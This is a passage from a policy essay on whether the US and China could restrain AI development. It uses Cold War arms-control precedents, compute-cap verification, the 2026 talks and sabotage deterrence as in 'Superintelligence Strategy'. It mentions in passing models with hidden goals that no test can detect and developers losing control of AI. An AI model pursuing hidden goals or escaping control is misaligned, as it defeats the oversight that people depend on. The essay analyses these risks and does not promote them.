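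The public pushed hard for the ban. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radioactive strontium was turning up in children's teeth. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev in October 1962. In June 1963, before the treaty, Kennedy promised that America would hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none.

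The 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout from nuclear testing, but it limited the armed forces little and barely slowed the arms race. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground testing programme and stayed ready to resume testing in the air. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the treaty would prolong American technological superiority by slowing Soviet progress. The United States conducted well over half of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after 1963.

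### The supersonic airliner

The American supersonic airliner had no direct military value, but politicians defended it in terms of national rivalry. Kennedy launched the programme in June 1963, the same week that Pan Am reserved several Concordes, which Britain and France were building together. The Soviet Union was developing the Tu-144, which became the first supersonic airliner to fly, in December 1968. Nixon's administration warned that without the project America would give up its leadership in aviation.

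On 24 March 1971 the US Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding for a supersonic airliner, days after the House had also refused, and the project ended before Boeing had finished a prototype. Senator William Proxmire led the opposition, which included economists who expected the aircraft to lose money, people who didn't want sonic booms over their houses, and scientists worried about the ozone layer. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had chaired a review of the project for the White House, testified against it.

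The Soviet Union, Britain and France won the race to build a supersonic airliner but gained almost nothing from it. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France, the countries that had paid for them.

This case should encourage people who want limits on AI, because concerns about noise, cost and doubtful benefits outweighed the fear of losing to foreigners. AI is also unpopular. Axios cites a University of Pennsylvania poll from spring 2026 in which only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. But Congress ended the airliner by withholding public money. Private investors pay for frontier AI, so Congress would have to forbid something to limit it. Opponents of the airliner also argued that winning the race would be worthless,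 and hardly anyone now says that about AI.

### What the refusals show

In all three cases the armed forces gave up little they needed, and only in the test ban could each side see whether the other complied. But because all three involved restraint, they can't show how often the same conditions led to failure. Two cases of refusal help correct for this.

In October 1949, weeks after Americans detected the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to renounce it as well, and pointed out that a test by any country that broke the pledge could probably be detected. In January 1950, Truman ordered the work to continue. Eminent insiders wanted restraint and compliance could largely be checked, but this was not enough to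 stop work on a weapon that looked as though it might decide a war.

The second refusal concerned missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States had them first and began to deploy them in 1970, although many senators wanted a mutual halt. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so a ban would have had to stop flight tests before either side finished them. The Pentagon didn't want to give up its lead. The Soviet Union followed within about five years and put the new warheads on larger missiles, which threatened America's silos. Henry Kissinger, who had helped make the decision, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences.

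Military value therefore seems to have the strongest influence on whether rivals accept limits, and verification matters mainly when that value is moderate. This is discouraging for the strictest AI limits, because the people who most want a cap on training believe it would restrict an enormously powerful capability. Some narrower limits look more like the US decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969. For instance, a state with reliable ways to launch its missiles loses little by keeping AI out of the launch decision, and Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

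AI also differs from all these weapons because it earns money. No company lost a market when Nixon closed the germ weapons programme, but a limit on frontier models would cost some of the largest US companies a great deal, and they could lobby against it.

### What an inspector could check

Reciprocal restraint would work roughly like the nuclear test ban. Two governments would choose a limit that each could catch the other breaking, and impose it on their own developers. Either could drop the limit if the other cheated. The usual candidate is a cap on the computing power used in one training run, since frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips running together.

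| What the rival wants to know | From outside | With inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Mostly visible | Confirmed for declared sites |
| How many advanced chips they hold | Rough estimate | Countable |
| Whether the chips are training a frontier model | Mostly guesswork | Partly, with methods still in research |
| Whether the model has hidden goals | No | No reliable test |

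Large data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips draws at least 150 megawatts, and its buildings, cooling equipment and new power lines are visible to satellites. Chips are harder to count from outside. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones, so sales records give a starting point, but smuggling makes the totals unreliable. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, with a range from ten thousand to several hundred thousand. Chips that Huawei makes in China don't appear in American records.

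It is harder to know what the chips are doing. The same cluster can train a new model one week and run an existing one for customers the next. Inspectors could read the developer's logs, but the developer could fake them, and an inspector who saw the real training code would learn secrets useful to his own country's companies. Researchers have proposed ways round this. In one, the developer commits in advance to a coded record of the training run, and a sealed computer that both sides trust repeats randomly chosen pieces of the run to check that they match the record. No government is publicly known to have tried this on a frontier cluster.

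Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that verification has worked when a weapons project was easy to tell apart from civilian activity and wasn't integrated into the economy, and that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. The second claim is doubtful at present, because the companies that aim at superintelligence train their products and their most ambitious models on the same chips, and the two are often the same model. The argument would fit better if a government had moved the work to a separate state project.

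In the trust dilemma, how reliable verification must be depends on the payoff from racing alone. Suppose again that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race 1 and racing alone 12. If a state cheats and its rival finds out in time, the result is a mutual race. A state then does better by keeping the deal if the chance of being caught is above 18 per cent. But if racing alone is worth 100, because the winner expects to dominate the world, the chance has to be above 91 per cent. Officials who believe most strongly in a decisive victory therefore need the most intrusive inspections, but they are also the most anxious about secrets.

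Such an agreement would change the domestic politics of restraint more than any other route. By accepting a safety rule at home, a government would also get its rival to slow down, and companies could no longer object that China was ignoring the rule. But governments would need to act before signing. Under nuclear safeguards, each country has to keep its own accounts of nuclear material so that international inspectors have something to check. An American president who promised a cap on training would likewise need legal power to impose it on OpenAI and Google, and people able to find out whether they obeyed, neither of which CAISI's voluntary agreements provide.

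### The talks of 2026

The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024 under Biden, achieved little. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks. According to a Fudan University analysis citing Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators were now the main coordinators on AI. The analysis described this as an advantage because those teams met often, and said the talks would probably focus on export controls.

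Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, claimed in May that a safety protocol was possible only because the United States was ahead. The test ban gives this claim some support, since McNamara sold it to the Senate as a way to prolong a lead. Other parts of the Cold War count against it. The United States was furthest ahead in missiles in the 1960s, when Moscow wasn't ready to accept limits, and serious talks on long-range missiles began in November 1969, as the Soviet Union was catching up. The American lead in multiple warheads made Washington less willing to stop. A country with a large lead can accept limits and stay ahead, but it can also hope to win, and it loses that hope when its rival is nearly equal.

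By June, Bessent was saying that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If he means this, he can't offer China any limit that would narrow the gap, which leaves him with measures that slow nobody. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials gave a more competitive reason for talking: Washington would learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

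The talks have followed that course:

- On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the mistrust around it, including American accusations that China steals AI technology.
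- Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, observed as the summit closed that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The next day both governments confirmed the alert channel, and they scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
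- On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.
- On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

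The Shenzhen agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, at least as Bessent described it. It is also very hard to check, because outsiders can't tell whether an officer chose a target or approved a computer's choice in two seconds. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and wouldn't be affected by it, but in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments seem to be choosing limits that don't weaken their position in the race, much as Nixon did.

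The alert channel could lead to a modest but binding limit on American developers. A government can only pass on incidents it knows about, and federal law doesn't yet require developers to report them. If Washington means to keep its side of the arrangement, it has a new reason to require those reports. The exchange on testing might similarly help CAISI, which would need established methods to explain to its Chinese counterparts. Neither government appears to have announced any result from the separate November dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

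### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could restrain each other without an agreement. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state would expect this, none would try. Rivals would also have reason to act if they thought its developers were about to lose control of the system.

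*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an attacker who starts with spying, then secretly corrupts a training run, then openly launches cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling, and finally bombs the data centre. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid false alarms. It argues that something like this situation already exists.

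The clearest difficulty is that nobody can say when a rival's AI programme would justify an attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance through AI would look for a long time like ordinary commercial progress, so a state might strike too early or wait too long. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. The threat also has to be believable, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

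Covert attacks are more plausible than open ones but may not delay a developer for long enough. The Stuxnet computer worm, which America and Israel are widely thought to have built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. A developer with backup copies of a model might recover faster. A developer with an eight-month lead would still be ahead after several such delays, though a rival that kept attacking could eventually erase that lead.

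Barnett and Scher argue that the threat of sabotage works only if each side protects its projects well enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, but leaves them exposed enough for the rival state to watch and damage. They think each side can probably see the other's projects well while frontier training needs thousands of chips in one place, but that this could change. They rate the risk of war in a stand-off based on sabotage as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and rate both as low under their preferred option, an internationally agreed halt. They ask whether the stand-off could turn into a verified agreement, since both require each side to see what the other is doing.

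In the worked example, deterrence depends mostly on being able to see what the other side is doing, and the threat of sabotage adds little. Suppose a rival that catches a state racing destroys its project, leaving it with 0 instead of the 1 it would get from a mutual race. The chance of detection needed to deter racing then falls only from 18 to 17 per cent when racing alone is worth 12, and from 91 to 90 per cent when it is worth 100. A war that left the racing state with −100 would lower the requirement in the second case to 45 per cent, but the attacker would suffer too and might not start it.

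A government that believed a rival might attack its data centres would have a motive to restrain its own companies that it lacks today. If Beijing might attack a data centre in Texas because of what one company was training there, Washington would want a say before the training began. It could cap the largest training runs or admit observers. It could also move the work underground, split it between sites and classify everything, which would leave the public and the rival knowing less. Even caps and observers would limit only what alarms a rival, mainly size and speed. A company could still train a smaller model with goals that nobody had checked, and no foreign government would have reason to stop it.
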